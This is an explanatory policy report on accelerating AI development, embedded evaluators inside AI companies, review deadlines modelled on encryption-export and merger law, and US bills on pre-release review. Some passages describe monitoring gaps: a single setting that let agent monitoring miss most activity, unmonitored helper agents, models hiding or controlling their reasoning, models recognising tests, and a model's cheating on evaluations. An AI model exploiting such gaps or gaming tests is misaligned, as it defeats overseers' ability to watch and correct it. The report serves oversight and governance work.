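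METR compared the pace of progress before and after October 2025 using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Overall, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very unsure of that number. Staff said AI mostly helped them with research and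 did little of it on its own.

In informal polls, employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because staff had put little effort into them and because a company speeds up less than its individual employees do. This fits its criticism of the February survey.

The main estimate has weaknesses too. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Still, METR's earlier objection looks well founded, because research seems to have sped up considerably while people were still doing much of it.

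### Redactions and the disputed threshold

Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could publish its overall conclusions, state that Anthropic had redacted material, and explain whether its findings depended on that material. METR acknowledges in its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, that Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR thinks is ideal.

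Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, but accepted that leaving them out made METR's work harder to check. This is a reasonable argument against publishing everything, but readers cannot tell how many of the redactions it applies to.

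METR has some independence from the companies it studies. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment from the companies, though they give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR also needs the companies' goodwill to be given inside access again.

McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. The main disagreement was about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought the company seemed to have crossed it already. On November 10, five days after METR's report, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what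 it expected from future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones.

### Did the assessment give earlier warning?

METR's report covered three models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic had finished training the first in July, the second in August or September, and the third in September or October. Without the report, outsiders might have learned nothing about them until launch day. Thezvi notes that including these models makes the acceleration much clearer, because public models' scores alone could also fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

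But launch-day documents had already shown part of this trend. The Opus 5.5 system card, from September 22, estimated that progress had sped up by at least 1.5 times, and the Haiku 5.5 card estimated 1.7 times. An official who read system cards carefully would have known the direction of the trend about six weeks before METR published, but only from the company's own estimates.

The report also doesn't help much with decisions about any one model. It estimates a rate of progress, but a hospital preparing for attacks needs to know what the next model can do to its network. The estimate is more useful for slower decisions, such as how many evaluators to hire and how often to repeat tests. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this.

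METR began seeing the internal data in mid-August, and the public got its conclusions in November. If METR could have briefed officials after its first three weeks, they would have had its findings about two months before the public did. Nothing public shows that any government received such a briefing or an unredacted report.

### Evaluators inside the company

Charnock and colleagues propose making this kind of access permanent. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside a company, usually in its offices, with access similar to that of employees doing the same kind of work. They can test internal systems, question staff and read internal records, then compare what they learn from each.

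There have been two short trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic. METR found that changing a single setting could make the monitoring miss most of an agent's activity. It thought this flaw would have been very hard to spot without knowing the company's infrastructure. METR also found that helper agents, which other agents start, were not being monitored at all. Anthropic fixed that within a day.

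The second trial followed the Hugging Face incident. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts with the help of AI agents, at a computing cost of roughly $400,000. They could not question the model involved, and about 10% of its activity was missing from the records.

As far as is known, neither trial delayed a release. Evaluators can do most of this work while training continues, though they take up staff time.

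Charnock and colleagues recommend the following arrangements:

- **Scope:** evaluators examine at least how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents can access, and whether models behave as intended throughout development.
- **Duration:** the assessment is continuous. Until that is possible, evaluators make regular visits that last as long as the work requires.
- **Timing:** a serious incident, a large gain in capabilities or a change in monitoring prompts a closer look.
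- **Disclosure:** evaluators publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company can redact sensitive information but not findings that merely make it look bad, and the evaluators state whether the redactions affect their conclusions.
- **Escalation:** findings go to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board if they are serious or unresolved.

These redaction rules are much narrower than those METR accepted at Anthropic, but the escalation plan would do little for governments at first. Charnock and colleagues eventually want evaluators to go to a government if a particularly serious problem remains after the board has heard about it, but they admit that this may be hard to arrange while companies take part voluntarily. A quarterly report could also come too late, since a company could train and release a model between two reports.

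They compare their proposal with inspection in other industries. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every plant, and a bank regulator keeps staff at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. But these inspectors and bank staff work for the government, so what they learn reaches officials immediately. Embedded evaluators from a non-profit would have no duty to tell the government what they learn unless their contract or a law created one.

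Both companies' chief executives have committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised them ongoing access, with desks and company laptops. McCandlish said the 11-week study was separate from that commitment.

### A change-only review step by step

Embedded evaluators would be well suited to review only what has changed in a model, because they would see the changes as developers made them. The EU already allows something similar when a company can show that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one.

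In a hypothetical example, reviewers spend 24 working days on a full assessment of version 1 of a model. For each risk, they record the results, the assumptions behind their conclusion, and the limit beyond which that conclusion would no longer hold. Ten weeks later, the developer has version 2, which has had more training on code and powers a new kind of internal agent. The developer reports no other important changes.

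| Area | Days for version 1 | Reason to look again | Days for version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking ability | 5 | More training on code | 5 (all tests, plus harder ones) |
| Help with biological weapons | 6 | No known change | 1 (quick benchmarks) |
| Staying within instructions | 5 | Any retraining can affect this | 3 (main tests) |
| Filters against misuse | 4 | Same filters on a new model | 2 (strongest earlier attacks) |
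| Monitoring of internal agents | 2 | New kind of agent | 1 (coverage of that agent) |
| Protection of the model's weights | 2 | No change | 0 |
| Total | 24 | | 12 |

The review takes half as long. If reviewers can do eight of the 12 days' work on a late checkpoint, only four days of work remain once the model is finished.

Reviewers also need rules for when this shorter review is not enough. They might return to a full assessment if:

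- a test result passes the limit set for version 1
- an assumption behind the first assessment turns out to be false
- the model is involved in a serious incident
- the developer trains a new model from scratch
- the full assessment is more than six months old.

The limit should stay fixed from one version to the next. Suppose version 1 solves 40% of the hacking tasks and reviewers set the limit at 55%. Version 2 solves 48% and passes. Version 3 solves 57%, which triggers a full assessment. Under a rule that allowed each version to gain up to ten percentage points on the last one, version 3 would have passed, despite a gain of 17 points since version 1.

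### Sudden gains and old evidence

A change-only review works best when reviewers can predict which abilities will improve. In the example, the extra training on code might improve version 2's reasoning and so also make it more useful for biology, which gets only one day of tests. Quick benchmarks would not show the gain if version 1 had already scored close to 100%.

A change in one area can also undermine a conclusion in another. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI's Astra is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without writing out its reasoning, and better at controlling the reasoning it does write. A monitoring system that reads a model's reasoning could therefore become less reliable even if nobody changed the system. Reviewers should retest any assumption that depends on how the model thinks or behaves.

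Faster progress also makes an assessment go out of date sooner. A safety margin that would have lasted 12 months at Anthropic's earlier pace would last about six months at twice that pace, and between four and nine months across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times. The six-month rule in the example might be too lenient, at least for abilities that are improving quickly.

Tests also become less reliable over time, because more capable models are better at recognising when they are being tested. But OpenAI found that models with better scores on one test tended to behave better in real use, even though the test did not predict exactly how often they would misbehave. This finding gives some support for using old tests to compare model versions, provided reviewers also add new ones.

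### Company control and confidentiality

The developer in the example wrote the list of changes, so it could avoid a test by leaving a change out. It might also omit one by accident, because many teams work on a model at once. Embedded evaluators could check the list against training records and ask the engineers about it. Outside reviewers would mostly have to trust the list, or rerun a few randomly chosen tests in areas that supposedly hadn't changed.

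The company also controls the evaluators' access. It can refuse a request, as the limits on METR and Redwood's work at OpenAI show, and under a purely voluntary arrangement it can decline to invite them back. Charnock and colleagues note that companies may also be more willing to ask for a review when they expect good news. The researchers suggest agreeing on access in advance and requiring a company to give the evaluators a reason for any refusal. A government could strengthen this requirement by asking to see the refusals.

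Confidentiality is an obstacle to publishing such reviews, since a list of what changed between two versions could help competitors copy the improvement. McCandlish's argument about a roadmap applies here, but much less to a government that keeps the list secret, and CAISI already handles confidential information from developers. Companies might still worry about leaks, or that officials would use the information to restrict a model, as they did with Fable 5.

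Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators write a largely unredacted report for a government when a company has failed to fix serious problems. Evaluators could send a short report of this kind whenever an agreed trigger occurred. In the example, officials would learn that version 3 had exceeded the hacking limit as soon as tests on a late checkpoint were complete, and could start warning defenders while the full assessment continued.

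## Fixed review periods for encryption exports and mergers

A review that covers only changes can be short, but limiting its scope doesn't require reviewers to finish on time. Executive Order 14409 has no rule for a preview that overruns its 30 days. Two older US systems, for encryption exports and company mergers, also start with a 30-day period. Under both, the company can usually go ahead if the government hasn't objected by the end of it. Each system uses a review clock, which is a fixed period with rules for when it starts, what can extend it and what happens when it ends.

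### Encryption exports

The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), controls exports of products that encrypt data. Companies don't need a separate licence for most of them, because they can use a standing exception. The conditions, set out in BIS's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, depend on the product:

- For most ordinary products, the company does its own classification, exports immediately and reports to BIS afterwards.
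- For encryption chips, software libraries, non-standard encryption methods and forensic tools, it has to send BIS a classification request.
- It also has to send a request for more sensitive products, such as high-capacity network equipment, unpublished source code and tools for breaking into networks. Even after the review, the exception doesn't cover sales of most of these to governments outside a list of favoured countries.

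If BIS hasn't told the company within 30 days that the product is ineligible, the company may export it under the exception. But it can sell most of these products to customers in the favoured countries as soon as it files the request, so the process works rather like a staged release.

The 30 days start when the company registers a complete request in BIS's online system. BIS can stop the clock by placing the request on "hold without action" to get more information or for any other reason necessary for an accurate classification. The regulation sets no limit on how long a hold can last. BIS can also ask questions after the 30 days are over. The company then has 14 days to answer, or up to 28 if BIS agrees. If the company doesn't answer in time, BIS may suspend the company's use of the exception.

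A company needs a new review if it changes a product's encryption functions or another feature that affects eligibility, but not if it patches, upgrades or renames the product without changing those features.

Under a 2010 rule, BIS ended the 30-day wait for most mass-market encryption products and kept it for only a few categories.

### Mergers

Before 1976, companies often merged before the government could work out whether the deal would harm competition, and courts were often unwilling to undo a merger afterwards. Congress responded with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which is part of the U.S. Code. A large merger now goes through these steps:

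1. Both companies notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department. From February 2025, the basic threshold was a deal worth $126.4 million.
2. They wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash offer to shareholders. The agencies can end the wait early, which is called early termination.
3. If an agency wants a closer look, it sends a "second request" for more information before the wait ends. The deal then stays on hold while the companies gather the material.
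4. Once they have substantially complied, the agency usually has 30 more days. Only a federal court can extend this period.
5. If the agency takes no action, the companies can merge. To block the deal, it has to go to court.

A company that thinks a second request is too burdensome, or thinks it has already complied, can petition a senior official who isn't responsible for the case.

Few deals get the longer review. FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* gives these figures, with percentages based on the deals for which a second request was legally possible:

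| Fiscal year | Deals reported | Second requests | Early terminations requested | Early terminations granted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 1,637 | 48 (3.0%) | 1,133 | 861 |
| 2021 | 3,520 | 66 (1.9%) | 2,124 | 417 |
| 2022 | 3,152 | 47 (1.6%) | 1,345 | 5 |
| 2023 | 1,805 | 37 (2.1%) | 780 | 0 |
| 2024 | 2,031 | 59 (3.0%) | 858 | 3 |
| 2025 | 2,006 | 41 (2.1%) | 911 | 265 |

In 2025, the agencies opened an initial investigation into only about one deal in ten. They have also resumed granting early terminations, and the Federal Register's *Granting of Requests for Early Termination of the Waiting Period* (2026) lists more from this year.

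The few longer merger reviews take far more than two 30-day periods. *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026), by the law firm Akin, puts the average for cases that become public at 9.1 months in the first half of 2026, down from more than 12 months for most of 2025. *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026), by the law firm Dechert, also found a drop of more than two months. In nine months, a leading AI developer would release three or four more models.

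### What happened when merger filings doubled

The number of reported deals more than doubled in 2021, and the FTC couldn't investigate them all in time. The FTC (2021) began sending some companies a form letter when their waiting period ended, warning them that the investigation was still open and that they would be merging at their own risk. The agency could do this because the end of the waiting period doesn't count as approval, and the government can still sue after a merger.

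WilmerHale's *The FTC's New "Warning Letter" in Merger Reviews* (2021) pointed out that a company that received a warning letter had to either merge and risk an investigation later or wait for an agency that no longer had a deadline. The FTC sent at least 204 letters between June 2021 and July 2022, according to The Day's *Pfizer, Thermo Fisher among 200 companies warned by FTC over acquisitions*. PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, reported that the agency had not undone any of the mergers.

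The fixed review period kept the backlog of merger filings from delaying every deal. But the share of deals that got a second request, a demand for more information that extends the review, fell by almost half between 2020 and 2022. Harmless deals also lost their chance of early termination, which lets a deal close before the period ends. The workload can't fully explain the lack of early terminations, because the agencies granted almost none in 2023 and 2024, when filings were back to normal.

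### The parts of a clock

| Part | Encryption exports | Mergers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Type of product and its technical features | Mainly the value of the deal |
| Start | Complete request | Complete notification, usually from both companies |
| Basic period | 30 days | 30 days, or 15 for a cash offer |
| Extension | Hold, with no fixed limit | Second request, then usually 30 days after compliance; a court can add more |
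| Result at expiry | The company may export | The companies may merge, but the government can still sue |
| Appeal | Under general export-control rules | Petition to a senior official |

The rules on extensions probably affect delay the most. Both systems have a basic review period of 30 days, but a hold or a second request can make the wait much longer.

### One model under two defaults

In an invented example, a developer submits a finished model on day 0 and plans to release it on day 30. On day 12, the reviewers ask for missing information about its safeguards, and the developer answers on day 18. Those six days don't count toward the review period, so the deadline moves to day 36. By then, the reviewers have finished their hacking tests but need ten more days to assess the safeguards.

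| Day | Permission by default | Refusal by default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 36 | The developer releases the model | The model stays on hold |
| 46 | Reviewers find a serious flaw, ten days after release | Reviewers find the same flaw before release |
| 53 | The developer finishes the repair, after 17 days of exposure | The developer finishes the repair and releases the model |

If the model has no serious flaw, refusal by default delays it ten days with no benefit. The delay could be much longer if the reviewers had to spend 30 days on another model before finishing this one. They would then finish on day 76, when a developer with a 60-day release cycle would already have its next model ready.

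The better default depends on how likely the unfinished tests are to find a serious flaw and how much harm the flaw would do before anyone could stop it. Suppose each day of delay does 0.5 units of harm, so the extra ten days do 5. If a serious flaw would do 1,000 units of harm, waiting is worthwhile when the remaining tests have more than a 0.5% chance of finding one. If the developer could withdraw the model quickly enough to limit the harm to 100 units, the chance would have to be more than 5%.

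The defaults also create different incentives. When the default is refusal, reviewers have little reason to hurry, while the developer has a strong reason to answer questions quickly. Permission by default forces reviewers to set priorities, but a developer can gain by answering slowly unless the review period pauses while reviewers wait for its answers.

### De Mooy's proposals for AI review

De Mooy wants the government's review of frontier models to have most of the parts in the table, starting with a published trigger. The tests can stay classified, but the government should publish the kinds of capability that lead to a review, the standard of evidence and how the NSA's director decides. A developer should be able to predict before training ends whether its model will need a review. She notes that export-control rules have long included public thresholds, such as encryption key length,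 while the government kept its assessment methods secret.

Training compute could serve as a simple screen because developers know it in advance. But De Mooy warns against defining risk by compute, since later training can make a model more dangerous without taking it over the compute threshold. She would combine compute with capability tests and a check on how the developer plans to release the model, including whether it will publish the weights.

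Her review would have a maximum length, and the developer could release the model when the time ran out. To restrict it for longer, the government would have to name a legal power and give its reasons. Officials could choose only from this list of outcomes:

- release
- release with conditions
- limited deployment
- a delay of fixed length while they gather more evidence
- restriction under a named legal power

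Each decision would come with written reasons based on published standards, a way for the developer to get the restriction lifted, and a right of appeal to a different authority. Officials could remove national security details from the reasons. De Mooy also wants yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

These rules would have helped in the Fable 5 dispute, in which Anthropic complained that officials gave it no details of the threat. The weakest part is the delay for more evidence. De Mooy says it should be limited but doesn't say to how many days, or how often officials could repeat it. In merger reviews, most of the waiting happens at this stage. An appeal also needs its own deadline, because after three months the developer would already have a newer model.

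### Proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026) also proposes release by default. Once CAISI has the staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, within a period set by law. If CAISI missed the deadline, for example because it lacked people or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

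Under this plan, CAISI could recommend fixes but not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. The developer could also share the model with other testers during the review, which would avoid testing first in the US and then in Britain, the sequence that caused trouble in September. A later version would need a new evaluation only if it crossed a set threshold. The EU's code similarly sets lighter duties for minor updates.

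The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objected that OpenAI's requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with every frontier release. It also noted that several of the risks CAISI would have to assess, including loss of control, have no agreed tests yet.

OpenAI's plan would allow a release if the assessment ran out of time, whereas a framework that Anthropic (2026) published eight days later would treat the lack of time as a problem. Under Anthropic's framework, developers would regularly hire independent evaluators, and a government agency would check that the work was adequate. If an evaluator had too little time or access, one option would let the agency seek a fine or stop the developer from releasing further models until it had corrected the problem.

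Anthropic's plan sets no deadline for reviews, so it doesn't limit how long such a ban could last. It does suggest ways to limit the agency's power, such as requiring it to ask a court for each penalty, or having emergency orders lapse after a set period unless a court upholds them. Anthropic presents these as options and says that governments could begin with something lighter.

OpenAI and Anthropic would both be subject to the rules they propose. OpenAI's version is less likely to delay developers, while Anthropic's gives them a stronger reason to allow outsiders enough time. Ball and Frazier's voluntary window of two or three weeks would be shorter than the export and merger periods, but a developer could withdraw from it at any time.

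### Where the comparison is weak

Encryption and merger reviewers mostly assess something that stays the same, but a developer may retrain an AI model during the review, sometimes to fix a flaw the reviewers have just found. If every change restarted the review period, developers would have a reason to leave such flaws unfixed, but if none did, they could submit a weak checkpoint and release a much stronger model. BIS's distinction between patches and important changes is a good starting point, though it is harder to apply to AI because a small amount of retraining can affect many abilities. Reviewers could be given a short extra period, perhaps five days, to recheck a repair and rerun the main tests.

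The tests for AI are also less settled. Network equipment may need an encryption review if it handles 250 megabits per second, which an engineer can look up. By contrast, METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how METR counted the model's cheating. Brundage (2026) found that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. Even with decades of practice, merger reviewers still take most of a year on difficult cases. AI reviewers would often reach the deadline without a clear answer, so more cases would be decided by default.

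Merger reviewers can also let most deals through after a quick look. Frontier models are new by definition, and a much larger share of them may need thorough testing. Reviewers could still end the review period early for minor updates.

A merger is difficult to undo, but the harm usually builds up over months or years as prices rise. A model with a serious flaw could help attackers within days. The developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did within hours in June, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Release by default therefore makes much more sense for a hosted model than for an open one.

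### The case against release by default

Release by default is most dangerous when the reviewer is short of staff, as CAISI is now. In the earlier example of 30 models a year and two review teams, the teams could finish only 24 reviews, so six models a year, or one in five, would be released without a finished review. A government that disliked the reviews could weaken them by cutting the budget, without changing the law.

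Refusal by default would delay releases more than approval by default. The queue would grow by six models a year, and after two years a new model would wait about six months for its review to begin. However, developers would have a strong reason to lobby for more reviewers. Merging companies already pay filing fees based on the size of the deal, and a similar fee could fund AI review teams under either default.

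Developers could also abuse release by default if they filed information late or left it out. They might submit a model with little documentation and send the important test results on day 29. Merger law deals with this by starting the clock only when the notification is complete and stopping it during a second request. Even so, some companies appear to have cheated. The home-care company Amedisys agreed to a $1.1 million penalty in a case over a false claim that it had fully answered the Justice Department's requests. The department has also accused the investment firm KKR of altering and withholding documents, and that case is still in court.

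The review period for an AI model could start only once reviewers have the model, its safeguards and the developer's own test results. But reviewers could cause delays by repeatedly calling the filing incomplete. A fair rule might give them three working days to list everything missing and let the developer appeal to an official outside the review.

The encryption rules also let companies sell to customers in favoured countries while BIS is still deciding, and a similar compromise could work for unfinished AI reviews. If a review ran past the deadline, the developer could release a hosted model to a limited group, and then to everyone after another fixed period unless the government obtained a court order. The developer would have to keep the weights private until the reviewers had finished or a court had ruled. Developers of open models would therefore wait longer than developers of hosted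 models, so they would need a right to a quick court decision.

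## Bills in Congress on review before release

No federal law requires a developer to let the government see a frontier model before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that could change that. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies more on disclosure and outside assessments. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

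The FRONTIER Act began as the safety rules in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released on June 4, 2026. According to LawAI, Trahan wrote that Claude Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her to support the draft. The sponsors later split it up, and Obernolte introduced the first version of FRONTIER in July.

In the table, "not reported" means that early summaries and press coverage leave the point open. The full text may settle it.

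| | MONITOR | FRONTIER | SAFE AI | Great American AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Advanced models; threshold not reported | July version: trained with over 10^26 operations | Frontier models; threshold not reported | Frontier models of developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue |
| What developers provide, and when | Whatever approval requires, before release; details not reported | July version: transparency and incident reports; larger developers add a safety framework and a yearly audit | Access for evaluators before internal use and before release; safety framework and incident reports | Transparency documents and incident reports; timing not reported |
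| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators | CAISI and independent verification organisations |
| Deadline for the government | Not reported | No approval step reported | Not reported | No approval step reported |
| If the government misses it | Not reported | Does not apply | Not reported | Does not apply |
| Power to block or limit | Refuse approval | Block dangerous models | Block a release; halt a model in an emergency | None reported |
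| Start | Not reported | July version: rules within 180 days, frameworks and audits after a year | Emergency orders almost immediately, most other rules after 18 months | Not reported |
| Status in December 2026 | Introduced December 3 | July version in committee; revision outlined November 19 | Discussion draft | Split into separate bills |

The date for MONITOR comes from Schiff's press release, which Targeted News Service carried. The full text of the revised FRONTIER Act had still not been released on November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

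The July version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), gives a more detailed picture of how disclosure and outside assessment could work. It has three tiers, which *Congress moves at tech pace* also describes:

- Any developer of a model above the computing threshold publishes transparency reports and reports serious incidents.
- A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, also publishes a safety framework and hires an auditor every year.
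- A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, also has an independent verification organisation assess how well it controls catastrophic risk. These organisations need a licence from the Commerce Department.

The verification organisation has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For a model that is good at finding software flaws, this means weighing how much it would help defenders against how much it would help attackers, which is harder than checking a test score.

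### One model under four bills

Suppose each bill is fully in force, and a developer finishes a model on day 0 with every test complete but one result in doubt. The developer considers a model dangerous if it solves at least 55% of a set of hacking tasks. This one solved 52%, but in so few attempts that the true figure could be from 44% to 60%. Evaluators need 14 more days to determine whether the model reaches the threshold.

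| Bill | Earliest lawful release | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MONITOR | Cannot be calculated | The developer needs approval, and no deadline for it is known |
| FRONTIER | Probably day 0 | The developer can publish its report and release the model unless the government steps in |
| SAFE AI | Day 0 at best, but with no guaranteed date | Evaluators may have settled the result earlier |
| Great American AI Act | Day 0 | Release does not depend on a review |

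If the MONITOR regulator waits for the hacking result, the earliest possible release is day 14 plus the time the regulator takes to decide. A regulator willing to accept some doubt could approve the model sooner.

Under SAFE AI, evaluators test a model before the company's own staff use it. If internal use was due to begin on day −30, the evaluators might have noticed the doubtful result then and settled it by day −16. But if the doubtful result appeared only in the final version, they would need until day 14 to settle it. It is also unclear whether the commerce secretary could block a model because of an uncertain result, or only after finding it unacceptably dangerous.

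FRONTIER's yearly audit would help only if it happened to fall in the weeks before release. Officials could still intervene, but they would have to learn of the doubtful result and act before day 0.

### Approval or power to intervene

If officials do not act, an approval requirement blocks a model's release, while disclosure with a power to intervene allows it. Approval is therefore safer when officials are slow or short of information, but it also causes more delay in those cases.

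Schiff bases his case for binding rules on competition. In October, he said companies had too much profit motive and "too much of a collective action problem" to police themselves, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. OpenAI has made much the same argument for shared rules. The main evidence against this argument is that companies sometimes hold models back anyway, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but a government can't count on every developer to do so.

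Requiring approval before release would also be a smaller change than it may seem. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The Commerce Department approved the broad launch of GPT-5.6 even though no law set out a process for doing so. A law could at least specify what developers had to show, but if it set no deadline, they still wouldn't know how long they had to wait.

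Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects to the opposite weakness. She argues that review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight, and that companies under review shouldn't help design the review. FRONTIER partly meets this objection by giving the government power to block. But Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wanted the July version to let officials push companies to fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The model in the example, which might or might not cross a hacking threshold, would hardly count as an imminent catastrophe.

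Anthropic's draft bill sets a similarly high threshold for blocking a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block one only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other agency could suspend it.

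Anthropic has an obvious reason to want a judge involved, because the government took Fable 5 offline with a letter. The draft would probably have prevented that shutdown, since officials would have needed to convince a judge that Amazon's finding threatened damage on this scale. But it might also prevent justified action. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents AI companies have recently disclosed caused that much harm. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER.

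Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on November 30. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes his outline for a law that includes risk assessments before a company trains a powerful model or uses it internally, independent tests, and government authority to block unsafe models. He also suggested a possible 60-to-90-day wait before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. This wait need not delay customers, because it restricts how the developer uses the model. It would give officials about one release cycle to study the model before the developer used it to build the next one.

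Some lawmakers think review before release is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, meaning systems that exceed human capabilities. Under such a ban, the government would still need to know which models were close to that level.

### The case against new rules

Opponents of regulation worry about delay, competition with China and conflicting laws. President Trump sees the industry as critical to global competition and the stock market, and has encouraged companies to police themselves, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, warned in March that rules "not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge".

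CCIA's chief economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of very little use for estimating the cost of a few weeks of federal review.

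Industry's best reason to support a federal law used to be that it would replace state laws. The June draft would have overridden state laws on how companies develop AI, for a period of three years, and *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade groups among its supporters. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft, reported in September, that would also have overridden state AI laws while letting the federal government block unsafe models.

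The three newer bills drop that exchange. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of SAFE AI, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, wants to leave Utah room to set its own safeguards. Letting states do this protects people if the federal rules turn out to be weak. But a developer could pass the federal review and still have to meet California's and New York's requirements, so companies have less to gain from supporting these bills.

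### Who would do the testing?

SAFE AI would need the most government staff, because evaluators would have to work at every covered company. The Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, ten times its reported allocation of $10 million, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending bill.

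Computing costs alone could use up CAISI's current budget. METR and Redwood Research spent roughly $400,000 on computing during their six days at OpenAI. If reviewers spent that much on each of 30 models a year, the total would be $12 million. A routine review might cost less than an investigation of a serious incident, but the $12 million leaves out salaries.

MONITOR and FRONTIER would move much of the work to private organisations, which can often hire faster and pay more than a government. These organisations would still need to recruit from the same few experts. Hatheway writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them.

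Private verification organisations also need a reason to be strict with the companies they assess. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the Commerce Department would revoke an organisation's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection. The organisation could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. Fathom thinks verifiers that compete with each other and are held accountable for real outcomes will improve their methods faster than a fixed set of rules would. But catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could keep its licence for years before anything went wrong.

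Neither government nor private evaluators would have settled tests for every risk. The Institute for Security and Technology raised the same objection to OpenAI's plan. Any missing test could delay a release under a bill that requires approval, but under a disclosure bill it would mostly just add a caveat to a report.

### Small updates and open models

Reviewing every minor update would quickly overwhelm any of these evaluators. The July text in the U.S. House of Representatives defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, one that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are adding a feature, letting customers retrain the model, and releasing the model's weights. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write more exact criteria.

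This definition handles new features well but is weaker on new abilities. If Anthropic had presented Claude Mythos 5.2, with its better hacking skills, as an update to Mythos 5.1, it could have argued that nothing about the deployment had changed. If the law allows it, the Commerce Department could close this gap by counting a large enough gain on a dangerous-capability test as a substantial modification.

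Under the July version, the department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, some dangerous models may fall below the threshold, and only Congress could change the law to cover them.
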